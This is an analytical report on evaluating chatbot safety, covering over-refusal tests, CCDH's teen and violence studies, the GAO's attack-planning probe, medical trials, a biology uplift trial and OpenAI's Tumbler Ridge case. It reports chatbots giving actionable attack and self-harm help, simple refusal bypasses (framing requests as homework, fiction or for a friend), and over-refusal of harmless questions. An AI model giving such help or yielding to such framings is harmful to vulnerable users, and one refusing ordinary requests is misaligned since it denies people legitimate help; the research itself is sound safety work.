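Suppose someone asks a question that could help an arsonist. Full instructions might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so they earn nothing. A flat refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation of fire risks might score 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, so training favours it. (These scores are invented.)

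This change means the model relies less on guessing the user's intention, which it cannot check. But somebody has to decide where general information ends and usable detail begins, and a partial answer can keep a dangerous conversation going. The change also complicates outside tests, because a tester who accepts only refusals will mark many partial answers as failures even when the model did what OpenAI intended.

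Classifiers are a further safeguard. They check the user's prompt, the model's reply or both, and can block the reply, bring up a helpline or pass the conversation to a human reviewer. Because a classifier is separate from the model, it may still catch harmful content when a user has persuaded the model to play a role. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that some content had got past its blocks, usually because the classifier rated it as less serious than it was. Classifiers are also part of the provider's service, so someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them.

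### Why refusing more has a cost

Suppose 1,000 people ask which common medicines are most dangerous in an overdose, and ten of them intend to hurt themselves or someone else. A model that refuses everyone turns away 990 people with ordinary reasons for asking, such as parents who want to know what to lock away. It may not stop the other ten, who can look elsewhere. A model trained to tell the two groups apart will still refuse some of the 990, and more of them if its developer makes it more cautious.

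Röttger and colleagues built *XSTest* (2023) to measure this problem, which researchers call over-refusal. It contains 250 harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Llama 2, which Meta released that year, refused 38% of them outright. Newer models seldom make such crude mistakes, but they still have to handle questions whose danger depends on who is asking.

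OpenAI has sometimes deliberately accepted more over-refusal. In 2026, it restricted practical information about weapons and security systems for teenagers, "even when there's no sign of violent intent", according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. A teenager who hunts with her family may lose some useful answers. OpenAI presumably thinks that few teenagers need this information and that a mistake could do very great harm. It also tightened its rules for all users on detailed reconstructions of past mass attacks, which historians and journalists ask about too.

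A refusal can also hurt the person who asked. Someone who mentions suicide and gets only a stock reply may not mention it again, so a good test has to count unhelpful refusals as well as dangerous answers.

### Tests scored against doctors' judgement

In a peer-reviewed study, *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (*Psychiatric Services*, 2025), McBain, Cantor and colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide, and 13 clinicians rated the risk of answering each one, from very low (such as a question about national statistics) to very high. The researchers then put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, which produced 9,000 replies.

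At the extremes, the models mostly agreed with the clinicians. None of the three directly answered a very-high-risk question, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. The models did not meaningfully distinguish between the risk levels in the middle. Gemini was much less likely than the others to answer directly, and sometimes withheld even basic statistics. A test that counted only dangerous answers would have made Gemini look best. However, the study used single questions with no earlier conversation, and the companies have since replaced the models it tested.

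In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health's advice on medical emergencies. OpenAI introduced this version of ChatGPT in January 2026 for questions about health. Doctors wrote 60 short cases, and the researchers varied details such as the patient's background and whether a relative played down the symptoms, which produced 960 replies. In cases that the doctors considered emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough 52% of the time. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes but told some patients with dangerous complications of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two.

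The study also found that a message directing suicidal users to help appeared less reliably when the patient described a specific method. Doctors generally treat a specific plan as a sign of greater danger, so this suggests that whatever triggers the message does not measure risk as a clinician would.

### Fake Friend and the retest of GPT-5

The best-known scripted tests come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British-American non-profit that campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies. For CCDH's *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers posed as three invented 13-year-olds. Bridget asked ChatGPT about self-harm and suicide, Sophie about eating disorders, and Brad about drink and drugs. Associated Press reporters reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. According to their story, carried by PBS as *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs,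 alcohol and suicide* (2025), ChatGPT typically warned against the risky behaviour but then gave detailed, personalised plans for it.

To measure how often replies were harmful, the researchers also sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through OpenAI's API, which businesses use to build the company's models into their own products. They classed 53% of the 1,200 replies as harmful, according to CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* When ChatGPT refused, the researchers could easily get round the refusal by saying the information was for a friend or a presentation.

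The 53% figure does not measure how often ChatGPT gives harmful answers to 13-year-olds, because the API does not attach a ChatGPT account's age to a request and lacks some of the app's safeguards. A reply about alcohol that is reckless for a child may be acceptable for an adult. The conversations in the app are better evidence of what a child would see, but there are too few of them to give a reliable rate. Repeating each prompt 20 times reduces the effect of randomness in the replies, but the result still depends on which 60 prompts the researchers wrote.

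Later in 2025, CCDH tested whether GPT-5 and its safe completions had reduced harmful replies. CCDH slides published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European online safety programme, report harmful reply rates of 53% for GPT-5 and 43% for the older model. CCDH took this as evidence that ChatGPT had become less safe.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks. According to session notes from Better Internet for Kids, the researchers reused the questions from *Fake Friend*, where CCDH had classed 53% of the older model's replies as harmful. Since the older model's score differed by ten points between the two tests, a ten-point gap between the older and newer models may not mean much. But the retest provides no evidence that safe completions reduced harmful content as CCDH defines it.

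The retest also found that 99% of GPT-5's replies invited the user to continue, compared with 9% for the older model. This difference is far too large to be chance, but CCDH may have changed what it counted as an invitation, since *Fake Friend* reported follow-up suggestions in 47% of harmful replies. The importance of the difference depends on what the model offered, because a distressed teenager would benefit from help finding a counsellor but not from help refining a starvation diet.

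### Killer Apps

In November and December 2025, CCDH and CNN tested whether ten chatbots would help with violence: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. They published the results in March 2026 as *Killer Apps*. The researchers posed as two 13-year-old boys, one in the United States and one in Ireland. The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel* describes 18 scenarios, nine for each country, including school shootings, stabbings, assassinations and bombings.

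According to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, the prompts contained clues to the boys' intentions, including racist and antisemitic remarks and the vocabulary of incels, an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them. The boys then asked about possible targets and weapons. The test produced 720 replies, 72 from each product.

The researchers counted a reply as help if it contained actionable information, such as where to buy a weapon or the layout of a school. They scored discouragement separately. Briefly's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes* defines discouragement as recognising the violent intent and warning the user about safety, morality or the law. A curt refusal would therefore not count as discouragement.

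Overall, the products helped in about three-quarters of replies and discouraged violence in 12%, but they differed widely. Perplexity helped every time, Meta AI 97% of the time and ChatGPT 61% of the time, according to Harici's *AI chatbots including ChatGPT and DeepSeek helped users plan violent attacks*. Claude refused in 68% of replies and My AI in just over half. Claude also discouraged violence in 76% of replies, so it must sometimes have given a warning without refusing. The other nine products discouraged violence only about one time in 20. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, went further than the others and encouraged violence in seven cases.

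Each product gave only 72 replies, so small differences between products could be due to chance. ChatGPT's 61% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, and the true uncertainty is larger because the replies come from only 18 scenarios. But the gap between Perplexity and Claude is too large to be due to chance.

OpenAI called the study's methods flawed and misleading. Malay Mail's *‘Happy shooting!’* (2026) quotes Google's more specific complaint that the researchers had tested an older model. Google added that its own review found that its current model gave nothing actionable "beyond what can be found in a library or on the open web". Results from a newer model do not change what the researchers obtained from the older one, though some of that information was probably public too. For example, a user can usually find a map of a school campus without a chat model.

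However, neither the age of the model nor the public availability of the information refutes the study's main finding, that most products helped boys who had made their intentions fairly clear before asking for anything practical. A shop assistant who sells a knife to a customer who has just talked about stabbing someone isn't excused because other shops sell knives. The point about public availability is a better objection to the claim by CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, that a user can go "within minutes" from a vague impulse to an actionable plan. The researchers scripted this progression, so they did not measure whether a chatbot speeds up a real person's planning.

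Ahmed also argues that Claude's results prove the technology to prevent such harm exists. The results show that a company could build a model that refused most of these requests. But CCDH did not test harmless questions, such as a pupil asking for directions around a school, so a product that refused everything would have had a perfect score. The study therefore did not measure how often Claude's caution leads it to refuse harmless requests from other users.

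### The GAO's test of attack planning

According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Its investigators spent up to 12 hours on each, trying to plan a mass-casualty attack with two of them and an attack on the electricity grid with the other two. All four refused some requests at first but eventually supplied information that could help with an attack.

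The GAO investigation is more informative than *Killer Apps* about what a determined adult can get from chat models. The investigators worked around refusals instead of following a fixed script, and they checked the information with experts and visits to the sites. They judged the resulting plans "largely viable", despite mistakes such as inaccurate maps and an attack date when the target event was not taking place. But they did not carry out the plans or test every instruction, and the GAO did not reveal which product gave which answers.

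Anthropic, which makes Claude, questioned whether the products had given the investigators any advantage over an ordinary web search. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it had not tried to measure any such advantage. OpenAI complained that the GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from what the investigators already knew or found elsewhere. This is a serious problem because a skilled investigator can turn a few scattered facts into a plan that a less capable attacker could not make. A better test would give one group a chat model and another only a search engine, then compare their plans.

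### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, after the lawsuits over Adam Raine and others. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes it as a set of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, not a separate app or model. ChatGPT turns these on for accounts known or suspected to belong to users aged 13 to 17. Teenagers cannot switch off the filter for sensitive content, and parents who link their accounts can receive alerts about some high-risk conversations. The under-18 section of the Model Spec tells the model not to suggest to these users that it has feelings, claim to be conscious, or play sexual or violent roles in the first person.

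Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, had tested ChatGPT in July and early August. After the launch, its Youth AI Safety Institute reran the prompts on the same kinds of account. The institute used more than 4,000 prompts in all and rated the product an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18.

For part of the test, the institute wrote 390 prompts about mental health. Three child psychiatrists decided that 201 of them called for a crisis response, as Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports. ChatGPT's replies to those 201 prompts changed as follows:

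| What the reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---:|---:|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

With 201 prompts, the ten-point falls and the rise in the last row are probably not due to chance, but the three-point fall could easily be. ChatGPT seems to have moved from recommending professionals towards recommending parents and other adults, which may be sensible for many teenagers but not for one whose parents are the problem. The comparison can't show that the teen features caused the shift, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the same weeks.

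Some replies were very good. When one fictional teenager described physical symptoms after purging, ChatGPT recognised that they were dangerous and advised her to tell her mother and see a paediatrician. It also refused explicit sexual role play.

The parental alerts did much worse. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert arrived within the hour. Raj reports in *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* that the institute received only four alerts in several weeks of wider testing, some of them hours or days late.

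OpenAI replied that parents' and teenagers' accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and that most of the testing may have finished before then. If so, this could explain why the new accounts produced no alerts. It does not readily explain why the longer tests produced so few, and the institute says that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours. It also does not explain the fall in hotline referrals, which should not depend on whether a parent has linked an account. In its full statement, in Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), OpenAI is more cautious on this point. It calls the findings inaccurate, but the only specific conclusion it draws is that the tests might not establish whether the alerts work.

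OpenAI also says, citing its own data, that it showed under-18s more hotline resources over the period, according to The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning*. This and the institute's finding could both be true if, for example, more teenagers raised these subjects or the app showed helplines outside the model's replies. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the number of hotline resources shown per crisis conversation.

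Both sides have an interest in the result. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) reports that the institute takes money from the AI industry, including the OpenAI Foundation, and let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors. Common Sense Media also sponsored Adam's Law, a California law named after Adam Raine, and the institute found that ChatGPT failed tests tied to three of the law's requirements. The law does not take effect until July 2027, so these failures did not breach it.

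CCDH published *Safety Not Found*, its own test of the teen version, in November 2026. Its researchers registered four accounts with a stated age of 13, in Ireland, Britain, the United States and Canada, and linked each to a parent's account. They classed 41% of replies about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs as harmful. The figure rose to 82% when they tried to get round the safeguards, for example by pretending a request was for homework, according to Independent en Español's *ChatGPT escribió una nota suicida para un “adolescente”*. Most of *Fake Friend* did not use accounts with a child's stated age, so this test is much better evidence about what children can get from the app.

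The two groups' findings seem to conflict. The News International reports that Common Sense Media did not find ChatGPT giving instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, whereas CCDH found harmful content in two in five replies. Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring. CCDH counts a reply as harmful if it contains any information that could enable harmful behaviour or presents it as positive or normal, even if the reply also includes a warning or helpline. In one case, ChatGPT wrote a child's goodbye letter to their parents as a supposed fiction exercise. The letter contained no instructions, but a suicidal child could still use it.

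OpenAI objected that CCDH's method does not reflect typical use. Few teenagers do send such a series of prompts, but pretending that something is for homework takes no technical skill, and a teenager who wanted the answer could easily think of it. OpenAI also objected that CCDH does not apply the method consistently to other companies' products, which would matter for ranking products but not for judging whether this one is safe. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that CCDH's research is supporting Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI, so CCDH also has a stake in the matter.

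### Providers' own results and long conversations

Developers publish their own safety results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models, and in separate posts. These results usually look much better. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reported a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader rated an updated GPT-5 as following the company's rules in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the version released that August.

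At about the same time, CCDH classed 53% of GPT-5's replies as harmful, although OpenAI had chosen hard cases for its own test. The tests used different prompts and standards, and CCDH's prompts also covered drugs and eating disorders. OpenAI checks whether a reply follows the company's rules, which allow partial answers, while CCDH checks whether the reply contains anything that could help someone do harm, so the same reply can pass OpenAI's test and fail CCDH's.

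Companies' own figures are most useful for comparing short conversations with long ones. In *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025), Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that raised a risk of suicide or self-harm, and in 86% of longer simulated conversations. Anthropic also had the model continue real conversations that older versions of Claude had begun, including some they had handled badly, and it responded appropriately in 70%.

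OpenAI acknowledged the same weakness in August 2025. For example, it said ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but might give an answer that broke the company's rules after many messages. The company later claimed more than 95% reliability on a set of difficult long conversations, though it wrote and scored that test itself. Common Sense Media (2025) assessed several chatbots and found that they often handled brief exchanges about mental health well but failed in longer ones. Most of the tests described here use short exchanges, so they may overstate the models' safety for someone like Raine, who talked to ChatGPT for months.

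Companies have since replaced many of the models in these tests. The newer ones may do better, but the companies' evidence for this can be hard to interpret. After the GAO's investigation, OpenAI sent the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's replies to GPT-6 Astra, its newest model. Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. But the investigators had adapted their requests to the older model's refusals and would presumably have done the same with Astra, so a fair retest would give them another 12 hours with the new model.

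To imitate real users more closely, KORA, a benchmark of AI products for children, uses a second AI model to play the child. korabench's *We evaluated the AI apps kids use* acknowledges that it is uncertain whether children really talk like that, and that the short test conversations miss what develops over weeks of use. Human testers may also behave differently from real children. An adult researcher playing a suicidal 13-year-old knows what counts as a harmful reply and can keep going until one appears, whereas a real child might give up after the first refusal or return every night for months. The researcher also never acts on the answer, so even a perfectly realistic script could not show how many children would.

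## Trials with volunteers and records of real use

In a scripted test, nobody has to act on the model's replies. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked members of the public to decide what to do about a medical problem, with or without a chat model, and compared their decisions.

### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten cases from everyday life, such as a student who suddenly gets a very bad headache at the cinema. For each case, they agreed on the best of five responses, which ranged from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

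The Oxford researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly divided them into four groups. Three groups each used a different chat model: GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Command R+, which searches the web before it replies. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each volunteer took up to two cases, and the researchers collected 600 responses from each group. For each case, volunteers chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

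The researchers also gave the full text of each case directly to the models. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of attempts and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Volunteers using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the volunteers with a chat model, which implies that it succeeded in somewhat under half of cases. It was also more likely to name the most serious possibilities. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action, and all of them tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

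In the trial, these chat models did not help people choose care, and people who used them understood the likely causes less well than people who looked things up in their usual way. The trial doesn't show that chat models lead people to choose worse care.

None of the volunteers was ill, and each received £2.25 for taking part. Someone who really has gallstones knows where it hurts without rereading a description, and has a much stronger reason to keep asking questions. But pain and fear might make them describe their symptoms less clearly.

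### Where the conversations failed

The researchers searched every conversation for the conditions the model mentioned. The table compares these results with what the models did when they had the full case.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chose the right course of action, given the full case | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Named a relevant condition, given the full case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
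| Mentioned a relevant condition to a volunteer | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

The models did worse when they had to rely on what a volunteer told them. Bean and colleagues read a random sample of 30 conversations and found that the volunteer's first message left out important information in 16 of them. The volunteer mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One volunteer with the gallstones case did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, which a doctor would have asked about.

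Two volunteers given the same headache case told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care, which was the right advice for a possible bleed around the brain. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign, so the difference in advice was not arbitrary, although the researchers treat it as an example of inconsistent answers to similar messages. The more serious failure was that GPT-4o gave the first volunteer reassuring advice without asking how the headache had started.

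Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, the volunteer often left it out of the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions volunteers listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. One volunteer explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". A chat model's tone is a poor guide to whether it is right, as Full Fact found with everyday facts.

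The researchers also repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human volunteers, and their scores did not predict which cases people would find difficult. This is a reason to be cautious about tests such as KORA, in which a model plays the child. Exam results were also a poor guide. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of its users got the case right. Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher, argued in a University of Oxford press release (2026) that AI systems need testing with real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials.

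### Trials with newer models

The Oxford researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and developers have since released much stronger models. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at asking for relevant context and recognising when someone may need urgent care. GPT-4o lacked these skills in the headache conversation. OpenAI cites physician-led evaluation, which can show that the replies improved but not that patients make better decisions after reading them.

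The largest newer trial supports the idea that a chat model should ask more questions. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five chatbots built on the company's Gemini models. They described their own symptoms, not a case someone else had written. One chatbot let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer products do. The other four interviewed the user, either with the standard questions doctors learn in training or with questions the model chose.

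The researchers then checked whether diagnoses that people had separately received from a clinician appeared among the chatbot's five suggestions. They did in 77.5% of cases for the chatbots that asked standard questions and 72.1% for those that chose their own. This difference could be due to chance, but all four interviewing chatbots did significantly better than the one that let the user lead.

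Chatbots that interviewed users were also significantly more likely to include the right diagnosis in their lists of possibilities than clinicians who read the same conversations and wrote their own lists. However, the clinicians could not examine the patients or ask them questions, and the researchers relied on users to report their diagnoses accurately.

This is good evidence that a chat model can suggest useful diagnoses to ordinary people with real symptoms, but it does not show that those people then made better decisions, which the Oxford volunteers struggled to do.

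Barr (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, reports a Google trial of a more modest use, preparing for a medical appointment. The 802 American adults in the trial used either a specially designed chatbot or a plain one built on the same model. The special version asked about the patient's situation, explained what to expect and helped write a list of questions for the doctor. Its conversations fitted the patient's health context in 98.9% of cases, a rate 8.5% higher than the plain version's. Clinicians' ratings did not correlate significantly with participants' ratings, so a patient's satisfaction is weak evidence that a clinician would approve of the conversation.

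That result also limits what we can learn from *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), in which 130 people preferred a chatbot that asked for missing context to one that did not. Their preference is not evidence that its advice was more accurate, though people may like the safer design, which would make it easier for a company to adopt.

None of these three Google studies had a group without a chat model, so they cannot show whether patients would have done as well with a search engine. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, had such a group. Students with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without one. The gain is probably larger than in the Oxford trial because medical students know which symptoms matter and can judge a list of possible diagnoses.

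### Novices in a biology laboratory

The GAO did not measure whether chat models gave its investigators any advantage over a web search. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, made that comparison for laboratory work that could be misused.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together represent the making of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the web and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the web. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much help they could give rather than how much the public versions would have given. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes all three companies, helped fund the trial and advised on the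 design but had no authority over it.

Four of the people with models (5.2%) and five of those without them (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models either cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The interval is so wide because the tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

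Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to chat models multiplies a novice's success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (A credible interval is the range in which the true value probably lies, given the data and the model's assumptions.) They put the probability of any positive effect at about 86%. The estimate suggests a modest benefit but does not rule out a small disadvantage or a substantial benefit. It is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, because the researchers designed this analysis after low success rates had made that comparison uninformative.

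Other results also point to some benefit. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, although few of them finished. But those who used the models most did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. This makes sense if much of the difficulty was manual, since manual skills are easier to learn from a video than from text.

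Chat models seem to help novices much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. They did better on every set of questions except one, which required long written answers. The two trials are compatible because someone can learn the right answer to a biology question and still be unable to carry out the procedure.

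The laboratory trial had low statistical power, and it also does not show how much later models would help. The models of mid-2025 often got technical details wrong, and a newer model that made fewer such mistakes might remove an obstacle that stopped many of the volunteers. People are also becoming more practised at using chat models, and developers are connecting the models to specialised biological software. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst the most advanced models could do.

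The trial also seems to have made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. The volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials, and the researchers simplified some of the tasks. Both groups had these advantages, though, so they affect estimates of how hard the whole project would be more than estimates of how much a model helps.

### Signs of crisis in ChatGPT conversations

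Trials can measure a chat model's effect on a few hundred or a few thousand people, but only the provider can see what hundreds of millions ask it. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. Some people fall into more than one category, so adding the percentages would count them more than once.

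These percentages sound tiny, but ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The number with possible signs of psychosis or mania was therefore:

$$800{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0007 = 560{,}000$$

The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives the same figure, which doesn't show how many people ChatGPT made psychotic. Many of the people counted were probably ill before they opened the app, and some may have turned to it because they were ill. The figure also counts people regardless of how ChatGPT replied, so it includes both someone who described a delusion and took ChatGPT's advice to see a doctor and someone whose delusion it encouraged.

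The figure of 560,000 may also miscount people in crisis, because real cases are rare and OpenAI acknowledges that its detection system raises some false alarms. If the system wrongly flagged a hypothetical one in every 2,000 healthy users, it would raise about 400,000 false alarms a week, and most of the 560,000 people would not be in crisis. The system also misses people who never mention their distress. OpenAI did not publish the system's precision or recall, so outsiders cannot correct the estimate for either kind of error.

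A better estimate of harms would require knowing how often ChatGPT replied badly to people in crisis. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut replies that fell short of its rules by 65% in real conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it did not give the rate before or after. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. More than a million people a week have such conversations, so the number of bad replies would differ greatly between the two cases.

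Even with that rate, people would disagree about which replies were bad. Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge replies in sensitive conversations agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

### Health questions

Health is a far more common subject than suicide. In January, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages were about healthcare and that one in four regular users asked about it each week. In July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that more than 300 million people a week did so.

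According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, the total had grown from 230 million in January. But OpenAI still cited 230 million in mid-June, so either the total jumped in five weeks or the company had not updated its figure for some time. The total also includes people who wanted help with an insurance form or a better exercise routine, for whom a bad answer would rarely be dangerous.

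Combining such a figure with an error rate from a scripted test does not show how many people a chat model misleads. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies in their test, but this does not mean that it misleads 150 million people a week. Most people who ask a health question are not having an emergency, and the doctors who wrote the test cases did not choose them to match what people usually ask.

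Even rare failures matter when so many people ask chatbots about their health. If bad advice seriously injured one in every million people who asked a health question in a given week, there would be about 300 injuries that week, and at a rate of one in 100 million there would be about three. OpenAI's figures don't show which rate is closer to the truth, or how many people benefited, for example by learning that a symptom needed urgent attention. The Google trials make it plausible that many people benefit, but they tested specially designed chatbots, and most people use ordinary ones.

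### Incident databases and the missing denominator

Two public databases try to collect known harms from AI. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, relies mainly on people to submit reports, usually news articles. Editors check each submission and add it to an existing incident or create a new one. An entry requires only an alleged harm or near miss involving an AI system, so a lawsuit can appear before a court rules on its claims.

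The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that relies more on automation. Software searches news from around the world, uses AI models to pick out articles about harms or hazards from AI, and groups those that seem to describe the same event. It covers far more news than a small team of editors could read, but it can misclassify an article or count one event twice if two newspapers describe it differently.

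Both databases are useful for finding examples and spotting new kinds of harm, but much less useful for measuring how common a harm is. They record a harm only if somebody notices it, connects it to a chat model and makes it public. A teenager's suicide is far more likely to be reported in a newspaper than a pensioner's bad reaction to a medicine, especially if the pensioner never tells her doctor where she got the advice. A rise in entries could mean that chat models have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists are more interested in the subject.

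Calculating a rate of harm requires the number of harms and the number of occasions on which harm could have occurred. The databases list only some of the harms and contain no count of conversations. OpenAI has a count of conversations but does not know what most users did afterwards. Dividing the number of harms in the databases by OpenAI's count of conversations would not give a meaningful rate, because nobody knows what share of the harms the databases include, and because they cover many companies' products while OpenAI's figures cover only its own.

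Medical studies often have the same gap. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a research review, describes an experiment in which evaluators judged only 31% of 94 ChatGPT replies about self-diagnosis to be correct. The review notes that the experiment did not measure how often people got a wrong diagnosis or delayed treatment as a result.

Hospitals could help fill this gap by asking every patient admitted with accidental poisoning whether a chat model had advised them, and asking similar patients admitted for unrelated reasons the same question. If the poisoned patients had consulted one much more often, that would suggest a real effect but not prove it, because people who like to experiment with supplements, as the man with bromide poisoning did, may also be more likely to ask a chat model about them.

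## Scanning conversations and reporting users to the police

A provider can read its users' conversations, so it may learn of a planned attack before anyone else. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI banned her but did not tell the police. Eight months later, she killed eight people in the town.

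### Tumbler Ridge and the threshold for telling the police

Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. After the automatic flag, human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI decided that she had broken the policy and closed her account, but did not refer her because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

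TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the suspect's conversations described gun violence and that staff debated whether to contact the police. British Columbia makes the more damaging allegation that the reviewers recommended a referral to the police and OpenAI's leaders refused. Nobody has published the conversations, so outsiders cannot judge how clear the danger was.

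OpenAI's threshold required a reviewer to believe that a user meant to hurt someone and would do it soon. The attack came eight months later, so the reviewers may have been right in June that nothing was imminent. If so, the threshold was more at fault than their reading of the messages, because it excluded a person who was dangerous but not yet ready to act.

After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for spotting banned users missed. On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and brother at home, then five children and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public, and passed it to the police.

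O'Leary's letter followed on 26 February, two days after a meeting with Canadian ministers. She wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, so that it could refer a user who posed a risk of imminent violence even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She said OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June under the new criteria. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, referrals to local helplines, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the automatic system's thresholds.

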